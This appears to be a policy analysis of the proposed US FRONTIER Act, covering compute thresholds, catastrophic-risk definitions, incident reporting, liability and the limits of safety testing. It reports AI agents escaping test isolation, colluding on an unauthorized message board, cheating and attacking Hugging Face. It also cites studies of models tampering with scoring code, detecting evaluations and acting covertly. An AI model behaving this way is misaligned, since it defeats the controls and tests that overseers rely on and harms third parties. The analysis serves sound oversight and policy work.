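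The June draft used revenue alone to screen out small companies. Its lowest tier applied only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) puts the upper tier at more than $500 million a year. But an AI lab can raise billions from investors and train a powerful model before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars without a product. With no sales, such a lab would have been exempt from the draft's frontier rules, however large its model.

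The July bill only partly closes this gap. A lab that spent $3 billion on AI and earned nothing would now count as a frontier developer, but it would fail the revenue test for the second tier. It would not need a safety framework or an auditor, and it would not need a transparency report until it released a model. Until then, its only regular duty would be to report critical safety incidents. Congress could fix this by dropping the revenue test and relying on spending.

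### What 10^26 operations means

A common approximation for the computing used to train a language model is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training data. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to learn from its error. Two models trained on the same 20 trillion tokens can end up on opposite sides of the threshold:

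- With 1 trillion parameters, training takes 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so the bill covers the model.
- With 50 billion parameters, it takes 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^24 operations, or 6% of the threshold, so the bill doesn't.

To bring the smaller model up to the threshold, its developer would have to train it on about 330 trillion tokens.

Many of the largest models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only the ones used. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in 2025, has about 1 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion per token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3 × 10^24 operations, so it is far below the threshold despite its size.

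Later training, such as fine-tuning, also counts toward the total, but the bill doesn't specify whether computing used to generate training data with another model counts.

### When a smaller model could be as dangerous

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language modeling had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained today with 1.2 × 10^26 operations in two years using about 1.5 × 10^25, well below the threshold. The estimate is uncertain, and it is based on how well models predict text, not on whether they can help build a weapon.

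*Distillation*, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, can be faster still. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned several existing models on about 800,000 examples produced with its much larger R1 model. One of them, with 32 billion parameters, beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several mathematics and coding tests. By the formula above, the fine-tuned model's original training had taken only about 3.5 × 10^24 operations.

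The bill's emergency orders cover models trained largely on a suspended model's outputs, so its sponsors clearly knew about distillation. But when a model is distilled from a stronger one, the threshold doesn't count the computing used to train the stronger model. Distillation is probably less of a concern for dangers that require broad specialist knowledge, which small models tend to lack.

A developer can also get better results from a model by giving it more computing power when it is in use, which the threshold doesn't count. In July's attack on Hugging Face, for example, the agents that mainly drove it used "an incredibly large amount of reasoning effort", according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They also shared their discoveries, which let them pool computing power from tests OpenAI had meant to keep separate.

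Most of those agents ran on an internal prototype that OpenAI describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it had already released. Yet Greenblatt (2026) estimated in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI may have run more agents on the prototype. Still, models of similar size can behave very differently, depending on how their developer trained them.

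### A threshold that can only go up

The bill requires the under secretary to set the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending so that they cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in efficiency. But the under secretary "may by regulation increase" the thresholds and has no power to lower them. As training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model needs less computing, and only a lower threshold would cover it. The bill also requires a review only every two years, long enough for the computing needed to halve three times at Epoch's eight-month rate.

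A good reason to allow increases is that, as chips get cheaper, universities and startups may pass 10^26 operations with models that are no longer unusually capable. But Congress could address both problems by letting the under secretary move the threshold in either direction. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, had asked for a "dynamic compute-threshold mechanism" in the June draft, according to ITIF's *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

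### Choosing models by what they can do

A federal requirement could also cover models with dangerous abilities instead of using a computing threshold. Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed this in June in the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to set "capability or other thresholds" and designate the models and developers that meet them. The department would give particular weight to whether a model could do the things the bill makes reportable, such as evading human oversight or helping with a major cyberattack.

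Moran's bill could therefore cover a small distilled model that the FRONTIER Act would miss. It also expressly covers a company that fine-tunes someone else's model if the changes bring it over a threshold. The Gladewater Mirror reports that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI supports the bill because he wants the government to identify such risks early.

Somebody has to test a model to find out whether the law applies to it. Before training a model, a developer can estimate how much computing power it will need, but may not learn what the model can do until months later, and a careless developer might never check. Nobody would have to report anything until the Commerce Department had finished its designations.

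A bill from Sen. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, defines frontier models even more broadly (U.S. Senate, 2026). It includes models that "could be modified" to perform well at seriously dangerous tasks, and systems that combine several models. Including combined systems would help cover groups of agents like those in the July attack. The "could be modified" wording might cover a great many ordinary models, since it is hard to rule out that someone could make a model dangerous with enough fine-tuning.

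The AI Kill Switch Act, which Moran and Lieu introduced on 23 July, measures computing in dollars. It would apply to companies with at least $500 million in yearly AI revenue and generally to models built with at least $100 million worth of computing power, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House AI kill switch bill unveiled OpenAI hack raises alarms*. As computing gets cheaper, the amount needed to reach the $100 million threshold would rise without a change in the law.

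Congress could combine the two approaches. A computing threshold would cover the largest models automatically, and the agency could add smaller ones that turned out to be dangerous. Developers of small models would be less certain whether the requirement would apply to them, but most would never be covered.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Once a developer is covered, most of its duties concern "catastrophic risk". The bill uses this term to decide what a safety framework must address, what an IVO assesses and when the commerce secretary can stop a model. A risk has to meet all of these conditions:

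- It is "foreseeable and material".
- The developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model would materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.
- The harm would come from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model would do at least one of three things. It could give help that isn't publicly available with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. It could act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it could evade the control of its developer or user.

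The bill excludes lawful activity by the federal government, harm to which the model didn't materially contribute, and information that people could easily find elsewhere. Another foundation model doesn't count as "elsewhere", so a developer couldn't excuse its chatbot by showing that a rival's gives the same answer. But the weapons clause has no such limit, so a developer could argue that help from a model anyone can download is already "publicly available" and therefore doesn't count.

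The single-incident requirement excludes harm that accumulates across many incidents. Suppose criminals use a model to run 20,000 separate scams that each steal $100,000. The total would be $2 billion, but no single scam would come close to the threshold. A court might treat the scams as one incident if a single group of agents ran them all, but the bill doesn't define "incident". The July definition is narrower than the June draft's, which, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out, didn't have this limit.

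Some large single disasters would also not be covered. If a model running part of a power grid accidentally caused 60 deaths, that wouldn't count, because the model wouldn't have helped with a weapon, committed anything like a crime or evaded anyone's control. If a model helped a terrorist build a truck bomb that killed 100 people, that probably wouldn't count either, because the list of weapons leaves out conventional explosives, which Moran's bill includes.

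Financial losses count only if they are losses of property, which doesn't include a fall in the value of shares. A cyberattack that cost a company $300 million to repair and took $5 billion off its market value would not reach the $1 billion threshold. Discrimination, job losses and election manipulation are also outside the definition, unless they led to deaths or property losses through one of the listed causes.

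The word "foreseeable" could be hard to apply to a technology whose behavior keeps surprising its developers. OpenAI, for example, didn't expect its agents to attack Hugging Face. In negligence cases, courts usually ask whether someone could foresee the general kind of harm, not the exact way it happened. If they read the bill the same way, a developer that knew its model was good at hacking couldn't defend itself by saying that nobody had predicted the particular target.

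### Would OpenAI have had to report the Hugging Face attack?

The bill separately defines the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report within 72 hours. The July attack is a useful test of that definition.

OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards to measure how well they could hack, and had tried to isolate them from the internet. In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get solutions to the test. According to Greenblatt, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board to help one another cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorized access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models.

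It was doubtful that state law required a report of the attack, because nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion. Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that California, New York and Illinois use the same four triggers for mandatory reporting. An official in California's emergency services office told legislators in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

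The original FRONTIER Act copies the four triggers but removes the requirement of death or injury from two of them.

| Trigger | State laws | Original FRONTIER Act | Does the attack qualify under the federal bill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or copying them without permission | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | No harm required | Only if the agents reached such weights |
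| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | Harm required | Harm required | No |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | No harm required | Probably |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Must show materially increased catastrophic risk | Same | Doubtful |

The answer depends mostly on the meaning of "loss of control", which the bill doesn't define. In ordinary English, OpenAI lost control of agents that got onto the internet against its wishes and attacked another company. But a lawyer for OpenAI could argue that it could still switch the models off, and that it did stop the tests once it noticed the activity. On that view, a developer that fails to monitor a model hasn't lost control of it as long as it can still stop it.

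The broader reading seems better, because a developer that doesn't know what its agents are doing can't use its power to stop them. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, compares the attack with a list of warning signs for loss of control and finds at least two, including "unauthorized resource acquisition". But Congress should settle the point explicitly. In June the institute warned that a law on reporting cyberattacks still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed it in 2022.

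The case for the deception trigger is weaker. The trigger's exception for evaluations designed to provoke deception probably wouldn't apply, because this test was designed to measure hacking. But although the agents tried to hide their cheating from the automatic scorer, Greenblatt found that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". Arnold and Llerena think the hardest part to satisfy is the increase in catastrophic risk, since an attack with no injuries and limited financial harm is far from a mass disaster. They also object that nobody can judge these questions without the information a report is supposed to provide.

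If the attack did count, OpenAI would have had to decide when the 72 hours began. The bill starts them when a developer has facts that support "a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. OpenAI's technical report gives several possible dates:

- Late May: An internal team sees an agent using the message board and notices unauthorized internet access.
- 27 June: A security alert leads staff to agents misusing an internal software service, but the on-call team advises that it needn't stop the test.
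- 5 July: Responders find that the service has an administrator-level compromise, take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials.
- 19 July: Another alert reveals suspicious activity, which OpenAI connects to Hugging Face the next day.

If the 72 hours began on 19 July, the report would have been due on 22 July, a day after OpenAI told the public. If they began on 5 July, it would have been due on 8 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July response didn't know how significant the agents' communication was. The bill doesn't specify whether a company "learns" something when one team sees it or only when managers understand it. An earlier report might not have prevented the attack, but it would have given someone outside OpenAI a chance to ask questions.

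Other bills would treat the attack differently. The AI Kill Switch Act requires reports only for events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, so it might well exclude this attack, even though its sponsors cited the attack as a reason to pass the bill. They had drafted it before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Moran's bill exempts behavior during a test only if the test was designed to provoke that behavior and the behavior doesn't suggest that the model would act similarly after release. OpenAI's test was designed to provoke hacking, not an escape, so the company would probably have had to report the incident within seven days.

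Moran's bill would also make some dangerous capabilities reportable before anything goes wrong. It would cover near misses too, where a developer avoids serious harm only through luck or someone else's actions. The FRONTIER Act has no reporting trigger for either.

### Models that never leave the company

The prototype behind most of the attack was never meant for release. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party for purposes other than development or testing. A company could use a powerful model internally for years without publishing a transparency report.

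The bill does cover internal use in other ways. A large developer's safety framework must explain how the developer decides whether to use a model internally. The developer must also send the under secretary a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. For the very largest developers, IVOs would assess those risks too. But a frontier developer below the second tier would only have to file incident reports, so a well-funded lab with no sales could use its best models with almost no outside scrutiny.

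Arnold and Llerena want reporting laws to focus less on releases and more on models that aren't public, because companies will often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and with fewer safeguards. They warn that developers who must share their risk assessments have a reason to look less carefully for risks if the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments. The bill's quarterly summaries could have this problem unless the under secretary's rules said what an assessment must include.

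After the attack, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pushed for the FRONTIER Act to go beyond reporting and set rules for how developers must contain models during testing, according to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026).

### Models that anyone can download

An *open-weight* model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so other people can run and change it. The FRONTIER Act does not exempt these models. Publishing the weights counts as deployment. If the model is already available in another form, publishing its weights can count as a "substantial modification" that requires a new transparency report.

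The definitions become hard to apply once a developer publishes a model's weights. Nobody needs authorization to copy published weights, so the trigger for stolen weights no longer works. The developer has also given up most of its control over the model, but the bill doesn't say whether the developer must report when a stranger's copy does something dangerous. An emergency order could stop the developer from distributing the model, but it couldn't recall existing copies. The order would bind strangers only if they knew about it and were acting together with the developer.

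It's also unclear who counts as a developer. When a company fine-tunes a model, the bill includes the computing used for the original training in the total. A startup that spent a few thousand dollars adapting an open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations might therefore become a frontier developer. The startup could argue that it hadn't "trained" the model with that much computing, since someone else did most of the training. Moran's test, which depends on whether the changes themselves made the model dangerous, is fairer to small companies.

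Strict rules on open-weight models could also hurt defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead. But OpenAI expects open models to match its prototype's capabilities soon, and the developers of those models won't be able to monitor how people use them.

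### The case for narrow definitions

In his office's announcement, Rep. Jay Obernolte defends the bill by saying it focuses "on the largest developers and most advanced models". California's legislators made a similar choice when drafting SB 53. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a revenue threshold to the bill's definition of a large developer "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups".

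Narrow definitions also protect the regulator's time. If developers had to report every unexpected action in every test, a small office could receive thousands of reports and miss a serious one. Developers might run fewer difficult tests in response, and everyone would then know less about the models.

These are good arguments for limiting expensive duties, but weaker ones for limiting a short incident report. Arnold and Llerena suggest using broad definitions for light duties and narrow ones for heavy duties. The FRONTIER Act partly does this. A loss of control is reportable even if it harms nobody, while the secretary can stop a model only over an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress could go further by making near misses reportable without giving the secretary more power to act on them.

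Widening the definition of catastrophic risk itself would have a drawback for the bill's critics, because Section 9 uses the same term to determine which state disclosure and auditing rules the bill overrides. If Congress added large-scale fraud or mistakes in critical infrastructure to the definition, states would lose the power to require disclosures and audits about those risks too, unless Congress also adopted Trahan's floor.

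## How safe is safe enough, and can it be measured?

The U.S. House text of the original FRONTIER Act would have IVOs judge whether the very largest developers' safeguards ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk".

### What the benefit test allows

Suppose a model will bring $100 billion in benefits but might cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. If the probability of the catastrophe is p, the expected loss is p × $1 trillion. The benefits outweigh the risk as long as:

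p × $1 trillion < $100 billion, or p < 10%

The model could therefore pass with a 9.9% chance of causing the catastrophe. The limit depends heavily on the inputs. To include deaths, the table uses the $13.7 million that the US Department of Transportation assigned to preventing one death in 2024.

| Anticipated benefits | Catastrophe | Probability at which the model fails the test |
|---|---|---|
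| $100 billion | $1 trillion in damage | 10% |
| $10 billion | $1 trillion in damage | 1% |
| $1 trillion | $1 trillion in damage | 100% |
| $100 billion | 1 million deaths ($13.7 trillion) | 0.7% |
| $100 billion | The deaths of all 340 million Americans (about $4,700 trillion) | 0.002%, or 1 in 47,000 |

At the other extreme, 51 deaths are valued at about $700 million. A model with $100 billion in benefits could pass even if it were certain to cause a disaster of that size, which the bill counts as catastrophic.

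The bill doesn't specify the value of a death, how many years of benefits to count, or what to compare the model with. If a rival already sells something nearly as good, the new model might add only $5 billion to what people would have had anyway, and the limit in the first row would fall from 10% to 0.5%. Developers would have an obvious reason to prefer the larger benefit estimate. Such forecasts can overstate benefits, as Wagener's $600 billion estimate for preemption did by crediting one policy with all the gains from AI.

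The comparison also counts every kind of benefit but only catastrophic risks, so ordinary fraud or job losses wouldn't reduce a model's score.

More seriously, the test compares totals and ignores cheap improvements. A $1 billion safeguard that cut the chance of the $1 trillion catastrophe from 9% to 1% would reduce expected losses by $80 billion, but the model passes without it. The bill asks IVOs to recommend the corrective actions "necessary to achieve" acceptable mitigation, so an IVO wouldn't have to recommend this safeguard. The test also assesses each model separately. If ten models each had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 40%.

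The people who benefit from a model may not be the people it puts at risk. Most of the $100 billion might go to a developer's shareholders and business customers, while the people at risk might live near a chemical plant that the model helps someone attack. Comparing only total gains and total losses makes this acceptable if the gains are large enough. In theory, those who gain could compensate those who are harmed, but no one can compensate people who have died, and few companies could pay for $1 trillion in damage.

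Counting benefits still has some merit. Blocking a model that would speed up medical research could also lead to deaths, and the test requires a lower probability for a worse disaster. A cautious IVO could apply it strictly. But the result depends heavily on a probability that nobody knows how to estimate well. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Amodei put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at 1 in 4. His estimate covers the whole technology, but an IVO would have to estimate the risk from a single model.

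It's also unclear whether a developer has to meet the benchmark. No clause expressly requires it, and the fines in section 5 are for failures such as withholding records or not filing a response to an IVO.

### Five other tests

Congress could use a different test or combine several. The first three wordings in this table are illustrations, and the other two draw on the FRONTIER Act and California's SB 1047.

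| Test | Sample wording | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical risk limit | "The yearly probability that a model causes 50 or more deaths must not exceed 1 in 5,000." | Nobody can yet calculate the probability reliably |
| Capability threshold | "If a model can substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer must apply the listed safeguards before using or releasing it." | Tests may miss the capability, and the safeguards may not work |
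| Safety case | "Before using or releasing a model, the developer must show with evidence that its catastrophic risk is acceptably low." | A persuasive document can rest on false assumptions |
| The developer's own plan | The developer must have "substantially complied" with its own framework | The plan may be weak |
| Reasonable care | The developer must take "reasonable care to avoid producing" a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Courts usually decide what was reasonable after the harm |

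### Numerical limits in nuclear power and aviation

In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden death that the average person living near a nuclear plant faces from all other accidents. Because the goal limits the neighbors' own risk, the plant's owner can't offset that risk with cheap electricity for people elsewhere.

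The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires the failure of an airliner's systems to be "extremely improbable" if it could prevent a safe flight and landing. Its guidance interprets this as about one in a billion per hour of flight. Regulators derived the number from accident records:

1. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours.
2. Aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours.
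3. Regulators assumed that an airliner had about 100 potentially catastrophic kinds of system failure. Dividing the allowance among them gave one in a billion for each.

Nobody can check a rate of one failure per billion flight hours by flying, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead measure how often individual parts fail and calculate how often those failures would coincide. If two independent pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

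The failure-rate calculations used for parts like pumps don't work for software, which doesn't wear out. Two copies of a program can also fail together because they contain the same mistake. The aviation industry's software standard therefore relies on stricter development and checking for more critical programs, without assigning them a failure rate. AI models present the same difficulty, and their developers understand much less about why they behave as they do.

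Even nuclear engineers, with decades of data on valves and pumps, can't be sure of their estimates of total risk. A common design target is core damage no more than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. The world's power reactors have run for a combined total of about 20,000 years, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima destroyed or badly damaged five cores, or about one for every 4,000 years of operation. That record is a reason to distrust calculated risks, although it doesn't test the American target because the reactors followed different countries' rules.

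Regulators in both industries can also change these numbers without Congress, because the nuclear goal is in a policy statement and the one-in-a-billion figure is in guidance, not statutes.

Guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive comes closer to what an AI law would need. The agency considers the risk of an industrial accident that would kill 50 or more people intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. Below such limits, companies generally still have to reduce the risk until further safeguards would cost grossly more than they are worth. That duty would cover the $1 billion safeguard that is left out of the FRONTIER Act's test.

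For now, a numerical limit on risk is probably more useful for setting other rules than for approving models. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to choose which capabilities need safeguards, and base most of their decisions on those capabilities.

### Capability thresholds

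A capability threshold replaces "How likely is a catastrophe?" with a narrower question that evaluators can at least test, such as whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. But test results are often unclear near the threshold, where they matter most.

In May 2025, Anthropic couldn't determine whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's threshold for help with weapons, so it applied the stricter safeguards. OpenAI did much the same two months later with ChatGPT Agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

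Both companies acted cautiously, but under their own policies. A statute could require this caution by mandating safeguards unless the developer can show that the model is below the threshold. It would also have to require a specific response when a model reaches the threshold. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444*, a bill on frontier models, would have developers describe their thresholds and give an "illustrative summary of the potential actions the developer may take" if a model reaches one. A developer could satisfy that clause without committing to any action.

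Thresholds also work less well for loss of control than for weapons. A biologist can list the steps in making a pathogen and check which ones a model can help with, but no one can list the steps a model would take to evade its developer in a way nobody has thought of.

### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Britain made oil companies write them for offshore platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. The company has to persuade the regulator, so missing evidence counts against the company.

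A safety case for testing AI agents that can hack might have this structure:

- **Main claim:** The agents can't harm systems outside the company during the test.
- **First supporting claim:** The agents can't reach the internet. The evidence is the network's design and the results of an outside team's attempts to break out.
- **Second supporting claim:** If an agent does get out, staff will notice and stop the test within an hour. The evidence is records from unannounced drills.

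Developers write down a safety case so that a new fact can refute it. In late May, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI team noticed agents with unauthorized internet access, which would have contradicted the first supporting claim. If OpenAI had needed a valid safety case to continue, it would have had to stop and fix either the network or the argument.

*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, identifies four arguments an AI developer could make that a model is safe. The first is that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, and the second is that outside controls would stop it. The third is that the model is trustworthy even though it could get around the controls. The fourth is that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. The first argument is the easiest to check but stops working as models improve, so developers will have to rely on arguments that are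 harder to check for the models that worry people most.

A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found it full of errors. The people preparing it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they missed the hazard that probably caused the fire. A regulator that accepts safety cases needs staff who can find the false assumption in a long, confidently written document, and CAISI has few such staff.

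### The developer's own plan

Checking whether a company follows its own framework requires much less expertise, which is why King likes the FRONTIER Act's lighter audits for all but the very largest developers. Such an audit can show that a company broke its promises.

But a company can also change its promises. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that made a significant change to its framework would have 30 days to publish a justification, and the next auditor would check the developer against the new version. Federal minimums for frameworks would limit such changes, if developers clearly had to meet them.

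### Reasonable care, SB 1047 and the SAFE AI Act

Negligence law already requires people to take reasonable care, which American judges sometimes explain with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under this formula, a company is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent, such as the $1 billion safeguard that would save $80 billion. Reasonable care can therefore be stricter than the FRONTIER Act's benchmark, even though it sounds vaguer.

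SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have written this duty into law. Earlier versions required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe, but legislators changed this to reasonable care in August 2024. The final bill would have required courts to consider the quality of a developer's safety plan, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with similar developers' plans, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation.

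In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly that the bill covered models because of their size and cost, without considering whether they were used in risky settings. He did not reject the idea of reasonable care, but because of the veto, no court has had to decide what reasonable care requires of a frontier developer.

A court could compare a company with other developers, but they may all be careless. It could also look at the company's records. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that thorough documentation can reduce a responsible developer's legal exposure as well as help overseers. But a company that expects to lose in court might avoid writing down its doubts, so a law based on reasonable care should probably also require companies to keep these records.

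*Strict liability* makes a developer pay for the harm it causes, however careful it was, which avoids arguments over whether it took enough care. A commentary published by LawAI, the institute where Bullock works, criticizes SB 1047's earlier "reasonable assurance" wording on these grounds. It argues that developers should face consequences whether or not the attorney general can prove that a safety plan was inadequate, because otherwise they will ask which boxes to check instead of how to make their systems safe. The commentary also proposes penalizing smaller accidents that suggest a catastrophe was reasonably likely, which would give developers a reason to act before one happened.

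The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, wrote model legislation for states that would let victims of catastrophes recover damages "without proving negligence, defect, or absence of human control". A milder model bill from the institute (2026) would treat AI models as products. Courts would judge whether an AI model was defective partly by how rigorously its developer had tested it before release, so the problem of measuring safety would return.

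Two federal proposals would also expand liability. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face would be an obvious example of one, since OpenAI didn't intend its agents to attack anyone. If the final text made this liability strict, Hugging Face wouldn't have to show that OpenAI's precautions were poor. It's less clear that a developer would be liable if a criminal deliberately used its model to attack someone, because the model would be doing what its user intended. Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

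Liability works well for harms like the Hugging Face attack, where the victim can identify the developer and the developer can pay, but poorly for the largest disasters. A developer worth $200 billion can't lose more than that, so its shareholders would lose no more in a $1 trillion catastrophe than in a $200 billion one. Nuclear power has this problem even though federal law requires plant operators to buy insurance and contribute to a shared fund after an accident. Together, the insurance and the fund provide about $16 billion, which would cover less than 2% of a $1 trillion catastrophe.

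Liability also needs careful drafting. In a June markup of OpenAI's blueprint, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology points out that the company would preserve liability for "severe harms" without defining the term or setting a standard of care. Congress would have to decide who could sue, and whether following the federal rules protects a developer completely or is only evidence that it was careful. ARI's *AI Liability Report* (2025) calls for more research on combining different approaches to liability, which seems sensible given how differently these rules treat small and large harms.

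### How many clean tests are enough?

Nearly all of these approaches depend on testing at some point, and there is a simple limit on what a clean test record can prove. Suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial. The chance that it passes n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

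(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. To show at the same confidence level that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, evaluators need about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if one failure occurs. Showing that it is below the aviation figure of one in a billion would take about 3 billion trials without a failure.

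Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high for a popular product. OpenAI said in July 2025 that people sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion prompts a day. If 1 in 10,000 of those prompts led to some failure, there would be 250,000 failures a day. Most would be harmless, and a catastrophe would need many other things to go wrong. The test therefore bounds only the rate of one kind of mistake, and someone still has to estimate how often that mistake leads to a disaster.

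The same arithmetic is a problem for Andrew Freedman's plan to hold verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes. Suppose a careless verifier approves models that together have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The verifier would still have about a 90% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe. So a regulator would have to judge verifiers by smaller incidents or by repeating their work.

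### Why AI tests break the assumptions

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and represent real use, and that the evaluator can recognize a failure. AI tests often violate all three assumptions.

An evaluator who runs 100 scenarios 300 times each has 30,000 trials, but those trials aren't independent if the model's failures depend mostly on the scenario. In that case the evaluator has learned about only 100 situations, and the upper bound on the failure rate is closer to 3% than to 0.01%. OpenAI's agents violated independence more severely this summer by sharing their discoveries. Scores from such runs are weak evidence of what each agent could do alone.

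Cheating also makes failures hard to recognize. METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks, for example by tampering with the code that measured its performance. An evaluator who relied only on the automatic scores would have recorded many of those 39 attempts as successes.

If a model can tell when it is being tested, its test results may not represent its behavior in real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. They scored each model by how often it would rank a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real example. Guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and the human baseline was 0.92.

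Bronson Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found in 2025 that recognizing a test can change how a model behaves. They trained o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or hiding information, and the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model also reasoned more often about being in a test. When the researchers altered its written reasoning to remove that awareness, covert actions became more common, so some of the improvement was probably due to the model recognizing that it was being tested.

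The problem got worse in 2026. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo thought it couldn't learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, a regulator can't infer from 30,000 clean trials how it will behave in real use.

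Tests also don't represent real use because attackers search for the rare prompt that works, then use it repeatedly. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues examined 12 published defenses against manipulated prompts. Most had reported attack success rates near zero, but those tests had used weak attacks. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defense, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

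Some of the difficulty in measuring AI safety comes from poor practice. Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 AI benchmarks in 2025 and found that only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. Evaluators can fix that with existing methods, but they have no agreed way to stop a capable model from detecting that it is being tested. Nat Purser of AVERI told the Associated Press that oversight is getting harder as models get more powerful.

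### What evaluations can still establish

Proving that a model has a dangerous ability is much easier than proving that it lacks one. If a model breaks into a realistic network without help, that one success is enough to show that it can hack. Capability tests are therefore good triggers for safeguards, as long as the law doesn't treat a model's failure on a test as proof that it is safe.

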